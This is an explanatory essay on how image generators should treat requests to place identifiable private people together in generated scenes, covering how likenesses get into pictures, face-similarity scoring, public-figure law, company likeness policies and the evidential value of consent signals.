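# How image models should handle requests to depict identifiable private people together

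## How real people get into a generated picture

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request (a prompt), from pictures the user supplies, or from both. Many of the results show nothing real, but people also use these programs to place friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers in scenes that no camera recorded. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week for the company's products, compared with 3 billion in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) two months earlier.

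A composite scene is a generated picture that shows two or more real people together in a situation nobody photographed. The system that makes it usually cannot tell who the people are or whether they agreed to appear, and the picture may imply a relationship that does not exist. The difficulty is greatest with private people, who have no public role that gives others a legitimate interest in depicting them. A rule for such requests depends first on how a person's likeness (the features others recognise them by, above all the face) gets into the picture, and on who could recognise them there.

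### Names, descriptions and photographs

The simplest way to get a real person into a generated picture is to name them. Generators learn from huge numbers of captioned images, and when a name often appears with the same face, the model learns to draw that face when given the name. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images this takes. They had versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly published generator, make 1,000 pictures each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, and compared the faces with the same people's photos in the training data. Resemblance was near zero for people with few training images and jumped at somewhere between 234 and 527 images, depending on the version and the group. Photos of the person alone seemed to matter more than group photos. One woman appeared in 706 training images but alone in only six,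 and the model reproduced her face poorly.

These are old models, and Verma and colleagues could do the count only because Stable Diffusion's training data are open. The number for a current product might be quite different. But most private people have far fewer than 200 public photographs captioned with their full name, and many share the name with somebody else, so a name alone will normally produce someone else's face. Google's Nano Banana 2 can fetch real images from the web as visual context, but this doesn't fill the gap because the image search does not work for people, according to The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models*. Verbal descriptions have the same limit as names. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) used them to get close to a much-photographed icon but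 expects only approximate matches for less documented people.

To depict a private person, a user gives the system a reference photo of them. A few years ago this meant retraining part of a model on a handful of pictures of the person, which took time and some skill. Current models such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 need no training step. They infer the person's appearance from one or more reference images when the request is made, according to *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026). Nano Banana 2 keeps subjects consistent across up to 14 reference images, according to Schmid's *Developer Guide* (2026). Google's developer documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, reminds users to make sure they have the necessary rights to the pictures they upload.

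Users can also include real people without uploading a photo. Google lets them give the model access to their Google Photos library, according to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*, and Meta has let them tag an account.

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, say a model has "indexical sufficiency" for a person if it can produce that person's likeness from its training alone, without a supplied photo. They argue that this affects who should act. If the likeness came from the training data, the developer can filter the data or test what the model produces. If it came from a supplied photo, there is nothing in the model to remove, so they lean towards controls on third parties and on the platforms that distribute the pictures. Their preference for those controls is less convincing for hosted products, where the company running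 the generator receives both the photo and the prompt before any picture exists. A list of blocked names, the obvious protection for famous people, does not protect a private person whose face is uploaded as a file.

### Keeping several faces apart

A model given reference photos of several people has to preserve each face and keep the faces separate. The makers of closed models publish few details, but openly described systems mostly work like this. The model starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps until a picture emerges. The system turns the words of the prompt and the reference photos into lists of numbers, and at each step a mechanism called attention sets how much each small patch of the picture draws on each of them. Nothing in this process guarantees that a patch that will become one person's cheek draws only on that person's photo. If it draws on two people's photos, the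 faces blend. If it draws on the wrong person's photo, two people swap faces, or one ends up with the other's hair.

*MultiBind* (2026), a benchmark for this failure, attributes the swaps to interference between several detailed references. In *ID-Patch*, Zhang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) show an earlier example, a group portrait generated by a competing method in which the person in the middle has the wrong face. The usual remedy is to tie each reference to a region of the picture, so that patches in that region use only that person's photo.

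The problem had shrunk but not disappeared in the models that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested in *MIBE*. They gave six generators reference images and prompts for scenes with two, four, six or eight subjects, mixing people and objects. Two human judges checked whether every subject appeared exactly once, looked like its reference, and did what the prompt said. The best generator, GPT-Image-1.5, satisfied both judges on all three points in 28.1% of its images, or 61.2% if one judge's approval on each point was enough. It did worst on the third point, who does what to whom. When a generator left somebody out, it could give the missing person's clothes or facial traits to someone else. Eight subjects is a harder test than most family pictures, and OpenAI has since released three newer versions, so 28.1% is probably too low for today.

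### Scoring a resemblance

To compare thousands of generated faces with the originals, researchers use face-recognition software. A model such as ArcFace turns each face into a list of 512 numbers. Its training pushes the lists for photos of one person to point in nearly the same direction, and the lists for different people to point in different ones. The score is the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

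cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means no particular resemblance. For example, with lists of three numbers instead of 512, the reference photo might give (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. If a generator makes three attempts and each of their lists also has length 3, the divisor is always 3 × 3 = 9.

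| Generated face | Sum of products | Score | Match at 0.4? | Match at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.89 | yes | yes |
| (2, −2, 1) | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.44 | yes | no |
| (1, 2, −2) | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 0.00 | no | no |

The choice of cut-off matters in the middle row, and no cut-off is official. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a study of transferring one person's face into a picture of another, used cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.4 to drop test subjects who looked too much like someone in its training data. Of 240 test pairs, 170 remained at 0.5 and 165 at 0.4.

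Ren and colleagues scored current products on about 300 people, comparing each output with an average over several photos of the person. In newly generated scenes, GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.64 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 0.50, both above the cut-off of 0.4. Scores dropped when the face was small (0.56 and 0.49 for faces under a tenth of the picture's height), when the user edited the same picture repeatedly (GPT-Image-2 went from 0.71 to 0.53 after four edits), and when the scene included more people. All three researchers belong to Phota Labs, which sells an add-on that beats these models in the researchers' own benchmark, so there is reason for some caution about the baseline scores.

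A high similarity score can also overstate how well a generator depicts someone, because the generator may have copied the reference photo, including the expression, instead of showing the person as they would look in the new scene. *AnyPhoto* (2026), which describes a system for generating group pictures of one to four people, compares each generated face with both the reference photo and a different real photo of the same person in the scene the prompt describes. Its system scored 0.587 on the first comparison and 0.424 on the second. Copying can account for part of such a gap.

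### Three meanings of "identifiable"

People use "identifiable" in at least three senses, and in practice a picture can show someone who is identifiable in one sense but not in another.

In the everyday sense, a person is identifiable if acquaintances would recognise them. Ren and colleagues ran a separate comparison, with about 1,000 judgements on ten people, in which only the subjects and people who knew them could vote. They reasoned that a stranger can compare a picture with a photo but may miss small details that affect the likeness. Acquaintances can also recognise a person's build, posture and coat, and the kitchen in the background.

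In the technical sense, a person is identifiable if software can match their face to a picture in some collection, which means the similarity score is above some cut-off. This requires a visible face and a collection that includes a picture of the person.

The third sense is legal. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person is identifiable if the company holding the data, or anyone else, can single them out, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on cost, time and available technology. Such means include a resemblance, a caption or a staff list.

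Coworkers can immediately recognise a man from his glasses and haircut in a cartoon made from his photo. Face-matching software is built for photographs, so it may find no face in the cartoon or give a low score. The man is still very probably identifiable in the legal sense, because his coworkers need no special means to recognise him and the company that runs the generator has received his photo.

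When a picture shows someone from behind in a known uniform, software has no face to match. Whether she is identifiable in the other two senses depends on how many people wear the uniform. If she is the only crossing guard at the village school, every parent knows who it is and anyone else could find out with a phone call, but if four hundred people wear the uniform, the picture shows nobody in particular. Bariach and colleagues describe a similar American case, in which a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of sight. The court treated whether he was "sufficiently identifiable" as a question for a jury.

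The chance lookalike is the hardest of the three. A user asks for "a woman at a bus stop", supplies no photo, and the result happens to resemble a real woman in another city. Her friends would recognise her, and software might report a match. It is doubtful that European law would treat the picture as data about her while nobody connects the two, but much less doubtful once someone posts it under her name. Bariach and colleagues collect lookalike disputes involving celebrities and advertisers, and conclude that there were grounds for a complaint where a resemblance could confuse viewers and someone intended it to. An accidental resemblance lacks that intent. No generator could prevent one without a collection of everybody's face, so a workable rule has to depend on what the user supplied and asked for.

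Bariach and colleagues also define likeness through viewers. They count a depiction as a likeness if it identifies a person well enough to leave people unsure whether it is really them. This seems the right place to start for private people, because the harm to them happens mostly among those who know them, and a test by software alone would miss the crossing guard and quite possibly the cartoon. Unless qualified, "identifiable" below therefore means recognisable by someone as a particular real person, from the face or from other details in or around the picture.

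### Five requests

Five requests serve as test cases from here on.

1. Family portrait. The user uploads three photos, one of themselves, one of a sister and one of their late father, and asks for a portrait of the three together.
2. Missing friend. Six friends posed for a group photo and a seventh could not come. The user asks the system to add the absent friend from another picture.
3. Colleague's embrace. The user wants a picture of themselves and a colleague embracing on a beach.
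4. Neighbours' kiss. The user uploads photos of two adults who live nearby and asks for a picture of them kissing. The user is not in it.
5. Councillor's envelope. The user asks for a picture of a shopkeeper handing cash to a local councillor.

These requests are nearly the same task for the generator, which takes a few faces from photos and puts them into one scene. The contact between people in the last three makes them somewhat harder to get right, and a mistake there can change the meaning. For example, if the model reverses the roles in the fifth, the picture shows the councillor paying the shopkeeper.

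The first two requests show why banning private faces would be a bad rule. The family knows the father died before that portrait was taken, so the picture misleads none of them, and it gives them an image of a real relationship. The absent friend belongs to the group and would have been in the photo on another day. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such pictures, but its claim that the most meaningful images are grounded in real people and memories is easy to believe, and Ren and colleagues name group and wedding photography as common uses. The other requests can be innocent too. Some colleagues are couples, and the two neighbours may be married and about to receive an anniversary card, but the photos alone are not enough to establish whether this is so.

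For what can go wrong, the basic map is the taxonomy that Bariach and colleagues drew up from earlier writing on online harms, most of it about deepfakes. It has seven categories:

- reputational harm, with financial and political damage as possible consequences
- sexual harm
- child sexual abuse imagery
- security harm, such as extortion, fraud and bullying
- representational harm, where the model bends a person's features or culture towards whatever was common in its training data
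- misinformation and the general loss of trust in pictures
- illocutionary harm, where a false picture forces someone to speak up and deny it

The envelope picture causes several of these harms at once. It damages two reputations, misinforms voters and forces two people to deny what it shows. The councillor at least has a public platform for doing so. The shopkeeper, like most private people according to Bariach and colleagues, may only be able to ask websites to take the picture down, which is slow. Even the family portrait can cause representational harm, if the model gives the father a smile he never had.

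Bariach and colleagues also separate the harms of making a picture from those that arise only when someone distributes it. A sexual image of a real person can wrong that person as soon as it exists. Reputational harm needs an audience, so the picture of the embrace does little damage on the user's own phone but may do a lot in the office group chat. The distinction is sound, but it helps a generator only a little, because the generator has to act before anyone knows where the picture will go.

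They describe the taxonomy as inductive and incomplete, and it does have a gap for composite scenes. All seven categories concern what happens to one depicted person or to society at large. The neighbours' kiss would count as two separate reputational harms, one to each of them, although the picture is false about them as a pair.

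## Private people, public figures and those in between

Most people would judge a generated picture of a prime minister by a different standard from one of a neighbor. Courts distinguished public figures from private people long before image generators existed, in cases about false or intrusive press stories, and AI companies now use the same terms. The terms fit image generators imperfectly, because a reporter knows who a story is about, while an image generator may have only a face to go on.

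### How courts decide who is public

The American definition comes from the US Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had sued a magazine publisher over a false article about him. Under earlier decisions, public officials and public figures could win such suits only by proving that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Court had to decide whether Gertz belonged to either group.

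The Court described two ways of becoming a public figure. Some people are so widely famous or notorious that they count as public figures for all purposes. More often, a person enters or is drawn into a particular public controversy and becomes a public figure only for the issues involved. Lawyers call such a person a limited-purpose public figure. Gertz was neither, and he held no government office. He had sat on city housing committees, served in civic groups and published books, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and he had never discussed the case behind the article with the press. The Court treated him as a private person.

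The Court also rejected a test that some of its justices had favoured three years earlier. Under that test, a publisher got the same protection for any story of general interest, whoever it was about. The majority in *Gertz* did not want judges deciding which subjects matter to self-government.

The European Court of Human Rights gives the subject much more weight. Its leading cases concern Princess Caroline of Monaco, who objected to magazine photos of her private life. She won in 2004 over pictures that showed her with her children, but lost in 2012 over a picture of her and her husband at a Swiss ski resort (Sjøvoll, 2012, *Case Law, Strasbourg*). That picture accompanied an article about the illness of her father, the reigning prince, and the German courts had accepted that the public had an interest in how his family behaved during it. They had barred two similar holiday pictures that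 served only as entertainment.

On the same day in 2012 the European Court decided *Axel Springer v. Germany*, about the newspaper *Bild*. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the points that judges must weigh:

- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person behaved before publication, for example towards the press
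- how the publisher got the information, and whether it is true
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- how severe the penalty on the publisher is

A private person unknown to the public can claim particular protection under these criteria, but a famous person keeps some protection too. The European Court has held, for instance, that rumours about a president's marriage were not a matter of general interest. Judge Boštjan Zupančič would have gone further. In his opinion in the 2004 case *Von Hannover v Germany*, he argued that the test was whether someone could reasonably expect privacy in the circumstances, not whether they were a public or a private figure.

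The European approach has a practical advantage for image generators, which can usually identify the subject of a scene from a prompt but not the people in it. However, neither court was considering invented photographs. The European judges ask how a photographer took the picture, a question that doesn't apply to a composite scene because no one photographed it.

A public figure, as the term is used below, is someone whose office, fame or involvement in a public controversy gives others a legitimate interest in depicting them. Everyone else is a private person. The following four people show how much this definition leaves undecided.

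An elected local councillor is a public official, even if few people outside the town know their name. In *Gertz* the Court said the public's interest extends to anything that might touch on an official's fitness for office, such as dishonesty. A councillor's beach holiday normally has no bearing on their fitness for office.

A man who falls into a fountain in a viral video watched by forty million people seems to remain a private person. In 1974 the US Supreme Court thought that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare". Phone cameras have made involuntary fame common, but fame of this kind is not a public controversy. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), a publisher argued that a much-discussed divorce had made the wife a public figure, and the Court refused to treat everything that interests the public as a public controversy. Someone filmed shouting at a school board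 about a disputed policy has joined a controversy, so a cartoon of the shouting is fair comment, but a picture of the same person in bed with a board member is not.

A celebrity's sibling who has no public role is not a public figure by birth, but European rulings on celebrities' families are mixed. After the European Court of Human Rights' 2004 judgment in Princess Caroline's case, a Berlin court ruled for the partner of a famous singer. In 2012, however, the European Court considered both Caroline and her husband public figures, although the couple said the public had never heard of him before the marriage. A sibling who stays away from cameras probably has a stronger privacy claim than one who has given up part of it by appearing in the celebrity's reality show.

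A private person who makes a social media account public lets anyone see the photos but does not take on a public role. Meta ignored this difference in a feature of its Muse Image generator, which let users make AI pictures of anyone with a public Instagram account by tagging the account. Moon (2026), in *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*, reported that Meta withdrew the feature in July. The European criteria take a person's earlier publicity into account, but the European Court has said that past cooperation with the press does not remove all protection. Posting holiday snapshots is a weaker reason to reduce protection than giving press interviews. However, someone who promotes diets to two million followers is a public figure, at least where diets are concerned.

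### The argument for unequal protection

Image generators could apply the same rule to everybody. The case for protecting private people more strictly has four premises:

- Pictures of powerful people serve public debate and satire.
- Public figures chose a role that brings exposure.
- Public figures can answer a false picture.
- Private people made no such choice and have no such platform.

The points about choice and reply come from *Gertz*, where the Court considered choice more important. Each premise is partly right, but none supports every conclusion people draw from it.

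The value of depicting the powerful is clearest in caricature, where everyone can see that the artist made the scene up, and much less clear in a fake photograph. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes attack ads that put candidates in compromising situations that never happened. Such pictures are easy to get. In *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated their spring tests of fake election images on six generators and saw real safety improvements at only one company.

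The Court in *Gertz* accepted that free debate needs some tolerance for falsehood, because publishers who must guarantee every fact will censor themselves. But that reasoning protects people who get something wrong while trying to report it, and a user who orders a fake photograph of a bribe has not made a mistake. Some rules give famous people more protection than other people. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI*, reported that Google Ads prohibits AI impersonation of public figures even when the advertiser discloses the use of AI. This is presumably because familiar faces help sell things, including scams.

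The argument that public figures chose their role has a different weakness. People who run for office accept scrutiny of what they do, but that doesn't mean they accept invented accounts of things they didn't do. Some public figures, such as a child actor or the survivor of a notorious crime, never chose the role. The Court knew that its generalisation had exceptions but still let the press rely on it, because deciding every case separately would have been unworkable.

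As for answering back, the Court itself conceded in a footnote that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie". Famous people have another advantage in that they can put pressure on the company that runs the generator. On July 8, 2026, the talent agency CAA publicly called on Meta to protect people's likenesses better (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). Meta switched off the tagging feature about two days later. Others had also criticised the feature, so CAA may not deserve the credit, but an ordinary Instagram user could hardly have got the same attention. A councillor is somewhere in between and may have no platform beyond a council newsletter.

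Private people can sometimes rebut a fake picture of themselves. If someone shows it to nine of the victim's colleagues, the victim can talk to all nine, whereas a senator cannot talk to every voter. But the colleagues may not believe the denial, and the victim still has to work with them.

None of the premises justifies faking intimate pictures of public figures. A realistic picture of two ministers in bed contributes nothing to a debate about their policies. When they took office, they agreed only to have their public conduct examined, such as their votes. If they publicly deny that the picture is real, more people will look for it. A mural of two presidents kissing can be good satire because nobody mistakes it for a photograph and the joke is about their politics. Public figures need the same protection from faked intimate pictures as the two neighbours in the fourth test case.

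The argument supports more freedom to depict public figures in their public role, but it gives no reason to refuse a picture just because it shows a private person. When a picture shows a public figure, there may be a public interest to weigh against possible harm, but for a private person there is only the user's own purpose, which is not enough to justify a risky scene.

### One company, two opposite rules

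OpenAI's earlier image generators, the DALL·E series, had safeguards meant to block all pictures of public figures. The company dropped this approach in March 2025, when it added image generation to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the new generator would depict adult public figures under the safeguards that already applied to uploaded photos of people. Those safeguards were meant to block, among other things, erotic and hateful pictures and realistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected benefits for education, history, satire and political speech.

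Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasoning that week in a blog post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that the company wanted its policies to apply equally to everyone, whatever their status. Its staff did not want to decide who was "important enough", so they created a list to which anyone the models were able to depict could add themselves. More generally, Jang argued that broad restrictions always feel safest to a company, which then overlooks the jokes and small pleasures they prevent, and that lab employees should not decide what people may create.

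This comes close to rejecting unequal protection, although OpenAI's own list of benefits depends on the special value of depicting public people. The opt-out spares the company from ranking people by importance, but those depicted have to opt out themselves. Within weeks, a commentator at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noticed that Australian politicians had either decided against opting out or did not know they could. The opt-out also mainly helps people whom the model can draw from a name. One reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" people, but a list of names would do very little for them.

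By July 2025, OpenAI's rules depended on whether a user supplied a picture of the person or described them in a text prompt. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) required users to get explicit consent before editing a picture of any real person, including a public figure. Users could generate a public figure, such as a senator, from a text prompt without asking, unless that person had opted out.

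Sora, the video app that OpenAI launched in September 2025, reversed the default for public figures, blocking them unless they had recorded and released their own likeness. By March 2026 it also accepted photos of family and friends if the user attested that the people pictured had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). A user could therefore animate a cousin by vouching for the cousin's consent, but could not animate a film star who had not signed up. OpenAI said it made Sora's policies stricter than its image policies because video is more realistic and adds motion and sound. That is a reason for more caution with everybody, but it does not explain why public figures should be allowed by default in one product and blocked by default in the other.

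Pressure from famous people may explain some of it. Sora users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston although he had never given permission to use his likeness. After he complained, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and issued a joint statement with him, the actors' union and talent agencies, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reports. OpenAI saw strong free-speech interests in depicting dead public figures but let their estates opt out. Its statement with the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. said that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness, and Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear who would count as a public or a historical figure.

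The two rules produced different results. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest, and the Columbia Journalism Review published the findings. Sora was highly restrictive, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, and xAI's Grok allowed anything. ChatGPT's refusals are a little surprising given the published rule. Some of the fifteen may have opted out, or the protest setting may have triggered another safeguard.

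OpenAI's current usage policies prohibit using "someone's likeness" without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic, and do not distinguish between public figures and private people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things the company tests for and has no separate rule for public figures.

### Knowing who is in the picture

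Any rule that treats private people and public figures differently requires the system to classify each face as one or the other. This is feasible for famous people, because a company can check prompts against a list of names and compare uploaded faces with press photos.

No such list exists for private people, and a face doesn't show whether someone holds office. The classifier that OpenAI built for uploads in 2025 had a much simpler task. It only sorted pictures into those with no realistic person, those with a realistic adult and those with a realistic child. It still failed to label about 22% of the realistic adults in OpenAI's test as adults, partly because the company had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

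A private person could enrol for the protection celebrities have by giving the company a picture of their face to check uploads against. YouTube offers something similar for video. According to Biometric Update, it has begun to extend its likeness detection to all creators in its Partner Program, who can then ask for the removal of videos that use their face. These creators already show their faces for a living, but someone who avoids publicity would have to hand a company the very data they want to keep private, and a leak could expose it. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has equally strong reasons to want the protection and to stay out of a face database. The system would also have to scan the faces of everyone else in an upload, most of whom never enrolled.

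Enrolment also works worse as more people join. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The expected number of false matches for one uploaded face is then

false matches = enrolled faces × 1/1,000,000

With 10,000 celebrities enrolled, this gives one false match per hundred uploads. With 100 million private people enrolled, it gives 100 false matches per upload, so almost any photo would seem to show someone who had opted out. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false matches, but the software would miss more of the people it is supposed to protect.

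An image model should by default treat anyone it doesn't recognise as a private person. This limits some political speech, because it covers thousands of minor officials who aren't on any list of public figures. The user can state the person's role in the prompt, but can also lie and describe a former girlfriend as a councillor. The model should therefore accept a stated role only where the picture would do little damage if the statement were false.

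### The councillor and the shopkeeper

In the fifth test case, a shopkeeper hands cash to a local councillor. Bribery bears directly on fitness for office, so the councillor, as a public figure, must put up with comment on it. The shopkeeper holds no office. Half the town may know the shop, but that doesn't make its owner a public figure, since Gertz was a private figure even though many people in Chicago knew him. If the shopkeeper had led a public campaign for a new zoning rule, they would be a limited-purpose public figure, and a cartoon about the campaign would be fair. A user cannot create such a role by putting the shopkeeper into a picture about corruption.

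The subject-based test that the Supreme Court rejected in 1974 would give the wrong result here. Corruption in local government is of general interest, so the shopkeeper would lose protection because someone else in the scene holds public office. It seems better to judge a mixed scene by the least public person in it.

Politicians can still be satirised when a request pairs them with a private person, because the joke about the councillor rarely depends on showing a real shopkeeper. The system can offer a cartoon in which the councillor takes an envelope from an invented figure. It should refuse a realistic photograph of the councillor taking the money, because officeholders have to accept criticism but not forged evidence. It also has to check the cartoon's background, since people in town will recognise the shopkeeper if the real shop's sign hangs over the invented figure.

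## Consent and the signals that stand in for it

A picture of two neighbours kissing is fine if both of them asked for it. Consent can make a generated picture acceptable, much as it can turn a trespass into a dinner party, an example the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd gave in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). But an image generator almost never observes the agreement. It receives photos, a prompt and perhaps a ticked box, and has to treat these as consent signals, meaning observable facts that make it more or less likely that a depicted person agreed.

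### What makes consent valid

Writers on medical ethics and on privacy mostly agree that consent should be informed, specific, free and revocable. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes all four conditions and also requires the person to express agreement by a statement or a clear action.

People can give informed consent only if they have a fair idea of what the picture will show and who will see it. A colleague who says "sure, use my photo" while thinking of a birthday card has not agreed to be shown embracing someone on a beach.

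Consent is specific if it covers the particular use in question. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, explains why this matters even for photos that anyone can see. People share information under the expectations of a particular setting, and moving it to a setting with different expectations can wrong them even if it was never secret. Someone who posts a beach photo for friends has not agreed to let others use it to generate new images.

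A person can consent freely only if they can say no without suffering for it. That may not be true of an employee whose manager wants a funny team picture, or of a teenager whose friends have all joined in.

When someone withdraws consent, a company can stop making new pictures of them and delete the ones it stores, but it can't remove copies from other people's phones. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

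Even a signature doesn't prove that someone gave informed consent. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of the term. In the first, a person understands what will happen to them and authorises it themselves. In the second, the consent satisfies an institution's rules, for example through a signed form. A patient who signs without reading has consented only in the second sense. The gap is wider with an image generator, because the person filling in the form usually isn't the one depicted.

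Some pictures are acceptable without consent. A late father cannot consent to appearing in a family portrait, and a cartoon about council business doesn't need the councillor's approval. A system that required proof of consent for every picture would refuse both. Consent signals matter most when nothing else justifies the picture, as with a request to show two people embracing or kissing.

### Seven signals, from weakest to strongest

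The table ranks the signals by what they prove about the depicted person's wishes. An attestation is the user's declaration that the people in the picture have agreed. A verified likeness is one that its owner recorded and released for use, after a check confirmed that the owner is the person shown.

| Signal | Who gives it | What it shows at best |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of a photo | the user | the user got hold of a copy |
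| Statement in the prompt | the user | the user claims a relationship or a permission |
| Attestation box | the user | the user saw the rule and claims to meet it |
| Public account | the account holder | strangers may look at these photos |
| Account setting | the account holder, if they chose it | strangers may make pictures from these photos |
| Verified likeness | the depicted person | certain people may put this person in generated scenes |
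| Approval of the particular picture | the depicted person | the person accepts this scene |

Having a photo of someone is weak evidence of their consent because photos are so easy to share, but what the photo shows can be slightly stronger evidence. Three pictures taken across a kitchen table suggest that the user knows the person, whereas a crop from a staff web page or a shot taken over a hedge doesn't. Knowing the person doesn't show that they agreed, but it may be useful evidence when the scene is harmless, such as a group photo with a missing friend added.

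A statement volunteered in the prompt may be slightly better evidence of consent than a ticked standard checkbox. For example, "This is for their anniversary, they asked me to do it" contains details that can match or contradict the photos and the requested scene. However, people who want to get around a rule soon learn which statements are accepted.

The biggest step in the ranking is from signals that the user gives to signals that come from someone else. A dishonest user can easily make any number of statements and tick any number of boxes, but cannot make a stranger's account public. However, a public account shows only who may look at the photos, not what they may do with them. An honest user's word is better evidence of whether the friend agreed to this picture.

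An account setting can directly record whether someone agrees to be depicted, but it shows consent only if the account holder chose it. If the company turned the setting on for everybody, it isn't evidence of a particular person's consent until they have seen it and left it on. The setting also covers only the account holder, not other people who may appear in the pictures they posted.

Only approval of the particular picture comes close to meeting all the conditions of valid consent, because the person can see exactly what they are agreeing to. They may still be under pressure to say yes, and their approval doesn't cover anyone else in the picture.

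### What a ticked box is worth

Suppose that 1,000 users upload photos of other people, that 900 of them have permission, and that a checkbox asks every user to confirm that they do. Say 99% of the users with permission tick it. Say 90% of those without permission also tick it, because they want the picture, assume their friend won't mind or don't read the text. These numbers are invented, but they don't seem to understate how well the checkbox works.

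| | Tick | Don't tick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With permission | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Without permission | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 981 | 19 | 1,000 |

The probability that a user who ticks has permission is

891 / (891 + 90) = 891 / 981 ≈ 90.8%

A ticked consent box barely changes the probability that a user has permission, which was 90% before the tick. The change depends on the ratio between the rates at which users with and without permission tick the box, here 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. The tick multiplies the odds of permission by 1.1, raising them from 9:1 to 9.9:1, or a probability of about 91%.

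Suppose the system sends the finished picture to the depicted person's phone and releases it only after a yes. Of the 900 people who agree, perhaps 540 (60%) answer. Of the 100 who don't, perhaps one appears to say yes because someone else has picked up the phone. A yes is therefore 60 times as likely when the person agrees as when they don't (0.60 / 0.01). It raises the odds of permission from 9:1 to 540:1, a probability of 540 / 541, or about 99.8%.

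The stronger signal blocks 360 pictures that the depicted people would have been happy with, while the box blocks nine. A missing answer is weak evidence that someone objects, since 360 of the 459 people who didn't say yes would have agreed. If a system required this signal for every picture, most of its refusals would be mistakes, and it could never make the portrait with the late father.

The box is also little help where it would matter most. If only 30% of the people who ask for an image of two neighbours kissing have permission, the same rates of ticking mean that a tick raises the probability of permission to just 32%. The requested scene is much stronger evidence of whether the user has permission.

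A consent checkbox still has some uses. In the example, it stops ten of the 100 users who lack permission, but also nine of the 900 who have it. Some of those ten will not have thought about their friend's wishes until they read the box. If a user lies, the company has a false declaration on record and can close the account for that, without having to argue about how harmful the picture was. The box may also move some of the legal blame from the company to the user, which is probably one reason companies like it. All of this does little for the person in the picture, who doesn't know that the user ticked a box.

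How the company words and places the box probably matters. People who see the same box at every upload will learn to click it away. They are more likely to read one that appears only when the prompt puts another adult in an intimate or embarrassing scene, and that asks whether that person has seen the idea.

### Sora's characters

OpenAI's video app Sora used a feature first called "cameos" and later "characters" to try to get consent from the person shown. Most of the feature would work just as well for still pictures.

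1. The owner made a short, one-time video and audio recording in the app, which served both to verify their identity and to capture their likeness, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*. They had to follow a series of instructions on camera, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports. TIME (2025) describes a face scan with a liveness check, which is a test that a living person is in front of the camera and not a photo or a replayed video.
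2. The owner chose who could use the likeness. OpenAI's *Characters* shows four settings: only me, people I approve, mutuals (users who follow each other) and everyone.
3. The owner could add instructions, for example that the character must never appear in violent or political content, or must always wear a felt hat.
4. When another user put the character in a video, the owner could see it, even if it was still an unpublished draft. They could delete it and report it.
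5. The owner could withdraw anyone's access at any time.

At launch, OpenAI blocked Sora videos of real people except through these characters and restricted uploads of photos with a realistic person in them, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). The card calls unauthorised use of a likeness "highly context dependent". Its safety evaluations include nudity, violence and extremism, but none measures whether the person shown had agreed. A classifier can check a video frame for nudity but not for consent, so OpenAI had to collect consent separately.

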